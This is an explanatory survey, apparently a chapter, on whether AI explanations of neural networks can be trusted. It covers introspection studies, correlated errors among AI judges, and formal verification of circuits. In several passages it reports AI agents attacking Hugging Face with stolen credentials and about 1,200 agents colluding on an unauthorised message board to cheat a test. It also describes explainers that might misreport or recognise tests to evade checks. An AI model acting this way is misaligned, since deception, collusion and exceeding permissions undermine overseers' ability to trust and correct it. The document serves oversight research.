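Most people who want an explanation from a model ask for one, without training anything. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will say about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. If the two patients differ only in age and the diagnosis changes, a faithful explanation should have mentioned age.

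The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the NSG is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, NSG ranged from 11% to 37%.

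An explanation might help merely because it is sensible, whichever model wrote it. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the outside model was stronger. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements.

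The advantage is consistent but small. In every family, the replacements gave roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of a self-explanation's predictive value comes from content that another competent model's explanation would also include. Some of the remainder may come from the written reasoning that many models produce before answering, which they can use when they explain themselves. The Gemma 3 models don't produce any, and their advantage was the smallest. Unlike the outsiders in the experiments by Binder and Li, the outside models here had no training on the subject's behaviour, and they might have done better with it.

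### Where outsiders do just as well

Some apparent self-knowledge disappears when another model gets the same evidence. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan discussed a model that wrote a sentence and correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting for how randomly it chooses among likely tokens. They counted this as introspection in a "lightweight" sense, because the temperature affects the sentence and the sentence affects the report.

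Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is like showing a patient a thermometer and asking whether they have a fever. The patient may answer correctly, but so could anyone else who looked at the thermometer. Song and colleagues propose that a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same computation or less.

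They varied the temperature of four GPT and Gemini models between 0 and 2 and asked for either a factual sentence or a crazy one. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second test, models judged their own temperature no more accurately than that of other models, and did no better than chance at either.

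That is a fair refutation of this example, but temperature is a poor test of privileged access. It acts on the token scores after the network has computed them, so the network has no direct record of it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has privileged access to states that are in its activations.

A study of grammar is harder to dismiss. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, gave 21 open models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured each model's real preference from the probabilities it gave the two sentences,

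Δ = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2),

and its stated preference from its answers to questions like "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If a model can consult its own knowledge, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. The study included such near-twins, trained in the same way from different random starting points.

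Stated preferences matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but once the researchers accounted for similarity, a model had no further advantage in matching its own. None of these models was trained to explain itself, so the finding doesn't contradict the gains that Li and colleagues got from fine-tuning, and it agrees with their result for Llama 3 8B. It also weakens the interpretation of *Looking Inward* as evidence of self-knowledge. The outsiders in that paper were models as different as GPT-4o and Llama, so the comparison can't separate self-knowledge from the advantage that any similar model would have.

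### Does the report depend on the right internal state?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection. First, the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't account for, which is their version of privileged access. Second, the model must represent something *about* its own states, which they call second-order computation. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeded some threshold could be very accurate without meeting the second condition.

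Singh and colleagues applied the first condition to experiments in which models learn to predict labels derived from their own activations. Researchers might divide sentences into two groups according to a model's activations on them, show the model some labeled examples, and ask it to classify new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input words alone, before any layer had processed them, and these matched or outperformed the models. When they based the labels on an arbitrary direction with no connection to meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. The models could therefore have succeeded by noticing what the sentences in each group had in common.

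In another well-known experiment, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic added the direction for a concept to Claude's activations and asked Claude whether it detected an injected thought. Claude sometimes did, and rarely claimed to when nothing had been added. The experiment meets the first condition by design, because nothing in the prompt reveals the injection. But the injection also puts the model in an unusual state, and Claude might have been reporting only that.

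Singh and colleagues separated the two possibilities on open models by adding trials that left the activations unchanged and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B roughly reproduced the original result, but they also reported injected thoughts on the new trials. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models failed to distinguish injection from prompt manipulation. Their reports seem to reflect a general sensitivity to anomalies.

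The second condition is stricter than interpretability needs. An alarm is useful if it goes off for the right reason, whether or not it represents anything about itself. But the confusion between prompts and injections would matter, because an auditor who believed the reports would look for the cause in the wrong place.

Two papers from October 2026 suggest the question is still open. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* argues that accurate reports are often not enough to establish introspection, and that researchers also need evidence from the mechanism that produces those reports. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* takes no position on whether models have privileged access without fine-tuning. It notes that a proper test in its setting would involve training a different explainer to predict the base model's responses.

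*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can change their internal states, not only report them. A model had to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns. After each turn it received a score computed from its activations, for instance by a classifier for positive sentiment. It had to raise the score without being told what the score measured. Since the text never changed, the model could raise the score only by changing its activations.

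The expected difference was statistically significant in 45 of 120 settings, but every effect was small. It was significant in 19 of 30 settings for Qwen3 8B but only 6 of 30 for the larger Qwen3 32B. These results don't count against self-explanation, which requires a model to read its states, not control them. If anything, they are mildly reassuring about activation readers, since a model with fine control over its activations might be able to change what a reader finds. The test covered four open models, and a model that fails it may still be able to control its activations.

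### Can a flaw corrupt the model's account of the flaw?

Having extra information about a model doesn't guarantee reliable explanations of its faults. A copy could explain most of a network better than any outsider and still get the defective parts wrong, because it has the same defects.

The hint experiment is a mild example. Before it was trained to explain itself, Qwen3 8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint made a difference in about half. Training largely corrected these predictions, so the model still had the information it needed to report how easily the hint swayed it. But Li and colleagues knew which fault to ask about and could generate thousands of correct answers to train it on. They advise checking self-explanations against more rigorous methods whenever the stakes are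 high.

Binder and colleagues tried something similar with sycophancy. They trained models to predict whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama predicted its own sycophancy about as accurately as GPT-4o did, but without the advantage it had on other questions.

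Asking a different model for the explanation helps only if that model doesn't have the same flaw. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it causes all five of their predictors to guess wrong, and they found that between 5% and 15% of explanations did so. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were exchanged, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar answer and a similarly misleading explanation. Asking either model to explain the other would probably not have exposed the real reason.

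The explanation in that case seems to hide a bias, but the case may not be typical. When the models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changes in sex, race or age did not. Mayne and colleagues think most of the errors occur because a complicated judgement is hard to put into words.

A model may be better able to explain its bad habits than flaws in its concepts, because a bad habit can leave the concepts intact. The Claude variant that put chocolate in recipes to please reward models still had ordinary concepts of chocolate and of reward models, and a natural language autoencoder that started as a copy of it sometimes named the motive. But if a model used a single direction both for statements that are true and for statements that sound confident, a copy reading that direction would probably call it "truth", because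 that is how the copy uses it. A model that represents the two separately would be more likely to notice the confusion, if it could read the activation at all.

None of these studies tested this directly, but the experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could plant both kinds of flaw in a model, train a copy of the model and an unrelated model to explain parts of the network that have nothing to do with the flaws, and compare how well they explain the parts involved in the flaws. If the copy kept its lead on the planted flaws, developers could use copies with more confidence. If it lost its lead only on the confused concepts, developers would need an explainer from a different family for the flaws that are hardest to describe.

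## What if the explainer is mistaken or dishonest?

Suppose an explainer labels a feature "flattery of the user", but the feature is active on any sentence that addresses someone directly. The explainer may have seen a misleading batch of examples, in which case it would probably do better with another batch. It may instead confuse the two ideas systematically. Other models trained on similar texts may share the confusion and approve the label when they check it. Or the explainer may know what the feature does and be hiding it, in which case it will also try to get past any check it expects.

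A wrong label looks the same whether it comes from random error, shared error or deliberate misreporting, but the remedies differ. Repeating the analysis reduces random error. Catching a shared error requires a checker that makes different mistakes, and catching deliberate misreporting requires a check that the explainer can't influence.

### AI analysts in a real investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents did and why. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The analyst agents explained written records rather than activations, but the investigators relied on them much as people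 would rely on explainers in the bootstrapping argument. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident, so to some extent it was explaining its own behaviour.

Some of the analysts' errors were ordinary slips. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts when there were none.

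Other errors were biased in one direction, with GPT-5.6 Sol often adopting the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private code repository, with an innocent-sounding description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the case, it said the first account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

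METR noticed no case of an analyst lying, but was not confident that it would have detected one. It thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available, and that shortage of labour is why AI explainers are attractive.

Random error is the easiest of the three problems to handle, since averaging steadied the noisy label scores and repeated sampling showed which of an activation oracle's answers to believe. There is less evidence about explainers that deliberately misreport. Barez and colleagues warn that deceptive explanations that automated oversight misses may do more damage when fewer people are involved. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that honest mistakes can also mislead developers, so ruling out deception would not be enough to make an explainer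 trustworthy.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Developers train language models on overlapping collections of text and in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Part of the difference may be because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. But models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

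When one model grades another's work, it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

Models are known to tend to favour their own writing when they act as judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that they also favour models whose mistakes resemble theirs. As a judge, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%). The preference for similar models remained after the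 researchers controlled for accuracy.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, using one leading model to check another will become less useful with each generation, even as people need such checks more.

An explainer can also share an error with the person who asked for the explanation. Barez and colleagues note that models may tend to confirm a hypothesis whether or not it fits their underlying computation, may tailor explanations to the user's apparent preferences, and may report only positive results. A model asked whether a feature represents deception may answer "yes" because the researcher seems to want that answer. Asking several models the same leading question would not help, because all of them would get the same hint. A better approach is to leave the hypothesis out of the question, as one of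 MAIA's tools does.

### What is a second opinion worth?

Suppose each of two explainers misses a flaw with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation *ρ*. The probability that both miss it is

*P*(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If two explainers each miss 10% of flaws and their misses are independent, both will miss 1% of flaws. If they share every blind spot, both will miss 10%, and the second explainer catches nothing that the first missed. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. This would happen, for example, if they always gave the same verdict on half of the flaws and judged the other half independently, because both would then miss 10% of the first half and 1% of the second.

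A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for today's leading models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses to a prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using models from different companies did not help much. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models from Google.

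The leading models' errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of much smaller open models. The table applies these figures to the example, still assuming that each explainer misses 10% of flaws.

| Second explainer | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| As different as a leading and a small model | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Worked example | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| As similar as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 6.0% |
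| Identical blind spots | 1 | 10.0% |

Small models make more errors, and the ones in this experiment were wrong about 34% of the time. But even if the second explainer missed 34% of flaws, at a correlation of 0.07 both explainers would miss only 4.4% of them. A mediocre explainer that misses different flaws from the first could therefore be a better second reader than an excellent one that misses the same flaws.

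This holds only if people follow up every objection, including the many false alarms a weak explainer would raise. Counting votes wastes the weak explainer's contribution. The three leading models chose correctly 93.3% of the time by majority vote, but adding the three Gemini models and five small ones lowered that to 91.5%.

Larger panels of similar models improve little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With an average error correlation of 0.391, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

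*n*ₑ = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more judges with the same correlation of 0.391 could not raise the panel's effective number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through shared errors.

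The correct answer to each item was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of these "errors" are defensible. However, Kohli found that hard items accounted for only a small part of the shortfall.

None of these experiments involved explanations of a network. Explainers that run their own experiments might make errors that are less alike, because the network's response can contradict what they all expected. But if they all choose the same uninformative experiment, they will all reach the same wrong conclusion.

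### Guardrails for automated interpretability

Barez and colleagues describe four risks of automating interpretability. An explainer's systematic error can spread to every feature it labels, whereas human investigators would be at least partly independent of one another. Automation also removes people's scepticism, common sense and knowledge of the subject. Researchers may trust reports too much because they look thorough. Finally, if developers use the explanations to improve models that then do more interpretability, existing errors may grow while the scores keep rising. Bootstrapping relies on this kind of loop, so the last risk applies to it directly.

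The survey proposes five layers of protection:

1. **Human samples.** Experts review a random share of the explanations, for example 5%, without knowing which ones the software has flagged or already verified.
2. **Consistency and causal checks.** The system repeats its explanations with different settings and different explainers, and sends inconsistent ones for review. It also tests some of them by intervening on the network.
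3. **Deliberate traps.** Auditors build features or mechanisms designed to fool the system, and see whether they succeed.
4. **Error rates.** The system states how confident it is, and researchers measure its accuracy on features whose explanations they already know.
5. **Rules for regulators.** Regulators treat an unchecked automated explanation as weak evidence, require records of which version produced it, and re-evaluate earlier analyses when the system or the subject model changes.

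Having people check a random sample of labels is a good way to estimate how common errors are, but a poor way to find a rare one. If a single false label hides a dangerous feature, a 5% sample will miss it 95% of the time, and a reviewer who does see it still has to recognise that it is false. Consistency checks between explainers can cover every label, but they miss any mistake that the explainers share. Because leading models' errors are correlated, agreement between two of them is weak evidence that a label is right.

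Traps come closest to testing for deliberate misreporting, but auditors can build only the traps they think of, and an explainer that recognised a trap might answer honestly only then. This possibility is hard to dismiss because researchers using natural language autoencoders have found signs that Claude sometimes recognises a test without mentioning it.

The survey also describes a stage in which AI agents look for deception in explanations written by other agents. Even so, it rates automated interpretability's robustness to deception as "low" and says automated methods should not completely replace human judgement in high-stakes decisions.

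### The regress objection

Using AI agents to catch other AI agents raises the question of who checks the agents doing the catching. In *Godzilla Strategies* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth compares this kind of plan to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. He thinks that even if researchers list ways the plan might fail and fix each one, something they did not foresee will always go wrong, and they will be unable to recover.

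People use an AI overseer when they can't see the relevant problems themselves, so they also can't see when the overseer gets those problems wrong, and can't recover from its mistakes. If they had a reliable way to detect bad aims in the new model, they could have used it to check the overseer too. Without one, they have no grounds for trusting either model.

The objection is especially awkward for interpretability, which is supposed to be the reliable way to find out what a model is aiming at. If people need an AI explainer to interpret a model, they have to know what the explainer is aiming at before they can believe the result, and finding that out takes interpretability. A second explainer brought in to examine the first would need to be examined too.

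The problem can arise even if the explainer has no hidden aim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another critic of plans to hand alignment research to AI, points out that developers can train a model to do whatever they can check. If they can't tell good work from bad, training teaches the model to produce work they approve of. For example, if a company's reviewers wrongly believe that its models are safe and always give the highest marks to reports that agree, training on those marks will not produce an explainer that tells the reviewers they are wrong.

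Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* compares the developers to a client who hires an expert in a field the client doesn't understand. The expert may hand over something that looks right and conceal its problems. Even an honest expert may misunderstand what the client wants without either of them noticing. Wentworth therefore expects the client's ignorance, not the expert's ability, to be the main bottleneck.

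Several readers replied to *Godzilla Strategies* that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Storage systems, for example, use error-correcting codes to recover data from faulty disks. Wentworth answered that engineers can use information theory to determine which errors a code will catch, and that nothing comparable exists for AI. Another reader added that safety engineering usually assumes failures are random and mostly independent. The experiments on AI judges show that this assumption can fail badly.

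Wentworth accepts that one AI could perhaps oversee another if people had good enough interpretability tools, but he argues that the tools would then provide nearly all the safety. A supporter of bootstrapping could agree and still want AI explainers to build the tools. Avoiding the regress then depends on whether people can check that the tools work without trusting the AI systems that built them.

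### Ways out, and where they stop

One way to stop the regress is to start with an explainer that is too weak to be dangerous. In *Utilizing AI for Alignment*, Eli told Wentworth that he was most optimistic about using weaker AI systems to align stronger ones. People may be able to trust a weak model without interpreting its internals, because it cannot plan and maintain a deception. Its errors are also more likely to differ from the subject model's.

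But a weak explainer is also limited in what it can explain. It may lack the concepts that a stronger model uses, and as a judge it would tend to reject correct explanations that contradict its own mistakes. A reader of *Godzilla Strategies* suggested a chain that starts with an ordinary Tokyo policeman and produces a slightly stronger one at each step. Wentworth replied that a plan with a hundred steps can break in a hundred places. The reader then proposed using many interlinked chains, so that no single break would matter, but this works only if the chains don't all break at the same point.

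Developers can also keep each explainer's task narrow. An explainer that sees one feature at a time, with no information about the rest of the network, may not know which of a million labels would be worth falsifying. Narrow tasks are also often easier to score. Chen and colleagues gave their agents problems that benchmarks could score, and they contrast these with tasks that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgement lets errors through.

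Narrow tasks do not prevent mistakes that the explainer shares with its judge, and not every task can be narrow. An explainer that is asked to describe a feature that is active on plans to avoid oversight can tell that the feature is important. Somebody also has to combine the small results into an answer about the whole model, and people find it hard to supervise work on questions like whether a model has a hidden aim.

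Developers could also set several explainers against one another, rewarding each for exposing errors in another's account. One of Wentworth's readers pointed out that customers do better when companies compete, and that science produces more truth when rivals refute each other's false claims. Wentworth doubted that people would have much influence over a contest between systems far more capable than themselves. His objection is weaker when the dispute is about a network, because an experiment can sometimes settle it. When no experiment can, people have to judge which explainer argued better, and the more persuasive one may be wrong.

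Competition also requires the explainers to remain separate. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. They were trying to cheat on a test, not explaining a network, so the incident doesn't show that explainers would agree on a false story. But it is good evidence against assuming that copies are independent just because their developers meant to keep them apart. The correlations in the second-opinion calculation come from honest errors. If explainers coordinate, their misses could be perfectly correlated on the flaws they want to hide.

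The most promising solution is to test the explanation instead of trusting the explainer. If an explanation wrongly predicts the effect of changing an activation, it fails the test whether the explainer was mistaken or dishonest. People then don't need to establish whether the explainer is honest, so they avoid needing a second explainer to verify the first, a third to verify the second, and so on.

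It stops only for claims that someone has turned into a test. A dishonest explainer could describe many mechanisms accurately but leave out the one that matters, and its claims would still pass every test. If the explainer also chooses the tests, it can choose ones that its explanations will pass. HyVE sometimes did this by accident, planning experiments that its hypotheses could hardly fail.

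## Can an explanation be checked without trusting its author?

Mathematicians can rely on a theorem without knowing who proved it. If the proof is in a formal language, a program can check whether each step follows from the ones before it, even if the author was careless, dishonest or a machine. Mathematicians still have to trust the program and read the theorem to see whether it answers their question.

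An explanation of a neural network could be checked without trusting its author if it had to pass a test that doesn't rely on the author's honesty or skill. People would have to choose the test, not the AI model that wrote the explanation. The weakest tests compare the explanation with the network's behaviour on a sample of inputs. Stronger ones also alter the network's activations and check whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. The strongest give a mathematical guarantee that covers every input in some range, but so far they work only for small networks or parts of networks.

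### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

In the simplest procedure, somebody draws new inputs at random after the explainer has submitted its explanation. A reader who has only the explanation then predicts what the network will do on those inputs. Simulation scores for labels come from this type of test.

If an explanation gives wrong predictions on a share *p* of inputs, the probability that it predicts correctly on all of *n* random inputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1,000 inputs, an explanation that is wrong 0.3% of the time has only a 5% chance of getting them all right. After 1,000 correct predictions, people can be fairly confident that the explanation is right on at least 99.7% of inputs like the ones they drew.

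Testing an explanation on some inputs doesn't guarantee that it holds for others. If a model writes insecure code only when the prompt says the year is 2024, tests that use only 2023 would support the false conclusion that it always writes secure code. Correct predictions also don't show that an explanation describes the right mechanism. Claude says it adds 36 and 59 by carrying the one, which correctly predicts the answer 95, but it does the sum in another way.

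### Replacing whatever the explanation calls irrelevant

Intervention tests can expose an explanation that gets the mechanism wrong. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides a theory for these tests. In this theory, an explanation is an algorithm that should faithfully simplify the network, so changing a variable in the algorithm should have the same effect as changing the matching activation in the network.

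Suppose someone's explanation of a network that adds three numbers is that it adds the first two and then adds the third. The intermediate sum is 5 for 2 + 3 + 4 and 7 for 6 + 1 + 1. Researchers copy the activation that supposedly holds this sum from the second problem into the first. If the explanation is right, the network should now answer 7 + 4 = 11. The share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

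*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that this measure assumes each variable has its own activations, which may not be true in real networks. Somebody also has to find the activation that matches each variable, often with an automated search. A search through enough candidates may find one that gives the right answers even though the network does not normally use it that way.

Causal scrubbing tests all the parts of an explanation together. As Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes it, an explanation implies that some activations could come from other inputs without affecting the behaviour, so the test makes those replacements and measures what happens. One of Redwood's own examples was a small model that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. In a simplified version, the explanation might have three parts:

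- Component A records only whether there are as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- Component B records only whether any bracket closes before one has opened.
- The model answers "balanced" if both conditions are met, and nothing else matters.

The test then goes as follows.

1. Choose an input, such as "(())", which is balanced.
2. Draw a random string that also has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as ")(", and give A the activation it has on that string.
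3. Draw a random string in which no bracket closes too early, such as "((", and give B the activation it has on that one.
4. Give every other component its activation from an unrelated string.
5. Let the model finish its computation, and record its loss, a number that is higher the worse the answer is.
6. Repeat this for many inputs.

Neither ")(" nor "((" is balanced, but if the explanation is right, the model should still answer "balanced". Researchers usually report the share of the loss that the explanation recovers:

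(loss with random answers − loss after scrubbing) / (loss with random answers − normal loss).

If the normal loss is 0.10, random answers give 0.70 and scrubbing gives 0.16, the explanation recovers 0.54/0.60, or 90%.

A high score is good evidence that, on average and on inputs like those in the sample, the model doesn't need the information the explanation leaves out. But errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. A vague explanation can also easily get a high score. If an author claims that every detail of the input matters to every component, there is nothing to replace, and the explanation recovers 100% of the loss. The score is little use unless readers also know how much the explanation ruled out.

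Random replacements may also miss the cases in which an explanation fails worst, as random removals did with the Mary-and-John circuit.

Causal scrubbing also needs precise definitions. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, apply it to hypotheses about what information is present at each part of a model. A program can count brackets, but testing the claim that a component records whether a text is flattering requires sorting texts into flattering and unflattering ones. If a language model does the sorting, people have to trust that model.

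### Testing the explainer on known answers

Researchers can also test an explainer on networks whose workings they know, such as models deliberately given particular aims or circuits compiled from programs. They can then compare the explanation with the truth instead of inferring its accuracy from predictions.

Testing an explainer on planted mechanisms measures its success rate but doesn't certify any explanation of a new network. If an explainer describes 95 of 100 planted mechanisms correctly, people can expect a similar rate only on mechanisms of the same kind. Mechanisms that arise in ordinary training could be harder to describe than any that researchers know how to plant, and a dishonest explainer might recognise that it is being tested. These tests are therefore most useful for rejecting explainers, since one that fails on easy planted mechanisms is unlikely to do better on hard natural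 ones.

### Certifying a circuit over a range of inputs

A circuit can agree with the full network on every image in a sample but disagree on an image with very slightly different pixels. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used neural network verifiers to rule this out. These programs can prove limits on how much a network's output changes as its input varies within a given range.

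They joined a copy of the network in which only the circuit runs to the original network, so that both receive the same input *z*. The verifier then had to prove that, for every *z* within a small distance of the chosen images,

‖circuit's output − network's output‖ ≤ δ,

where δ is the tolerance. To find a circuit, they started with the whole network and removed one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still went through. For comparison, they ran the same search with an ordinary test on sampled inputs. "Robust" is the share of circuits that stay within the tolerance over the whole range.

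| Images | Robust, sampled | Robust, certified | Components, sampled | Components, certified | Seconds, sampled | Seconds, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 | 2,971 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 | 612 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 | 991 |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 | 180 |

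The certified circuits are only slightly larger, so the sampled circuits were missing just a few components. But on small vision models, certification took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle leading models.

They also looked at the values researchers give the components outside a circuit. Circuits found by setting those components to zero or to their average stayed within the tolerance only 33% to 63% of the time when the components could take any value they might have over the range. Wang and colleagues used averages, though nobody has shown that their circuit would do as badly.

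Even a perfect certificate may not single out one explanation. In a toy example from the paper, a network combines the outputs of six components with XOR (which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1), and the result always equals the second input, *x*₂. Component 1 outputs *x*₂, so a circuit with only component 1 is perfectly faithful. Component 2 outputs *x*₁ and component 4 outputs *x*₁ XOR *x*₂. Combining these also gives *x*₂, so a circuit with only components 2 and 4 is just as faithful, although it shares no components with the first. Preferring the smaller circuit is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't show that the network relies on component 1 more than on the others.

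### An explanation that shortens a proof

A certificate shows that a circuit agrees with the network, but not that anyone understands what the circuit does. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test of understanding. Someone who knows how a network works should be able to prove that it performs well without trying every input, so the better the explanation, the shorter the proof can be.

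Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

A brute-force proof runs a model on every input. It gives the exact accuracy and needs no explanation, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

The explanation is that the attention head attends much more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 12 gets nearly 12 times as much as 10. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues used these facts to write shorter proofs.

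The "cubic" proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the sequence [20, 60, 5, 12], it checks simpler versions such as [20, 60, 20, 12] and [5, 60, 5, 12]. Because of the way attention averages its inputs, a model that gets all the simpler versions right must also get the original right. The three numbers have at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations, and the proof assumes the least favourable order for each one.

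Shorter proofs group all the numbers well below the largest, and assume that the sequence contains whichever of them would do the most harm. The table gives the average accuracy each type of proof guarantees.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

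The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. The next step shortens the proof by only another factor of 16 and loses 25 points.

The refinement in the last row reduces the accuracy lost by taking worst cases separately. Suppose a model's margin of success is the sum of two parts that depend on the same number *y*. When *y* is 0, the parts are 0 and 10, and when *y* is 1, they are 10 and 0, so the margin is always 10. But a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 + 0 = 0, because it uses *y* = 0 for one part and *y* = 1 for the other. The refinement moves whatever depends mainly on *y* into one part before taking the worst case, which recovers the full 10 in this example.

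The team wrote 102 proof strategies (brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic ones) and tried them on all 151 models. They validated the approach on another 604 models that read different quantities of numbers. In each case, a general argument shows that the result of a certain calculation on the weights can never exceed the model's true accuracy. Anyone can check the argument once, run the calculation on a particular model, and rely on the result without knowing where the explanation came from.

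The procedure resembles causal scrubbing, but it assigns the worst-case value, rather than a random one, to everything the explanation leaves out. An incomplete explanation therefore weakens the guarantee but can't make it false, so the guarantee could be used to grade explanations. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely, though the fit accounted for only 41% of the variation even where the trend was clearest. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading mechanistic explanations from any source because they measure accuracy and simplicity together.

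### Can compact proofs grow?

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used the method to compare two explanations of the same networks, which combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the symmetries of a shape. The proof based on an earlier explanation guaranteed essentially nothing, while the proof based on the paper's new explanation gave useful guarantees for most of the trained networks. A check that ignores who wrote an explanation should distinguish between explanations in this way. But a true explanation can also fail this check, because it may leave too much open or because someone may still find a better way to turn it into a proof.

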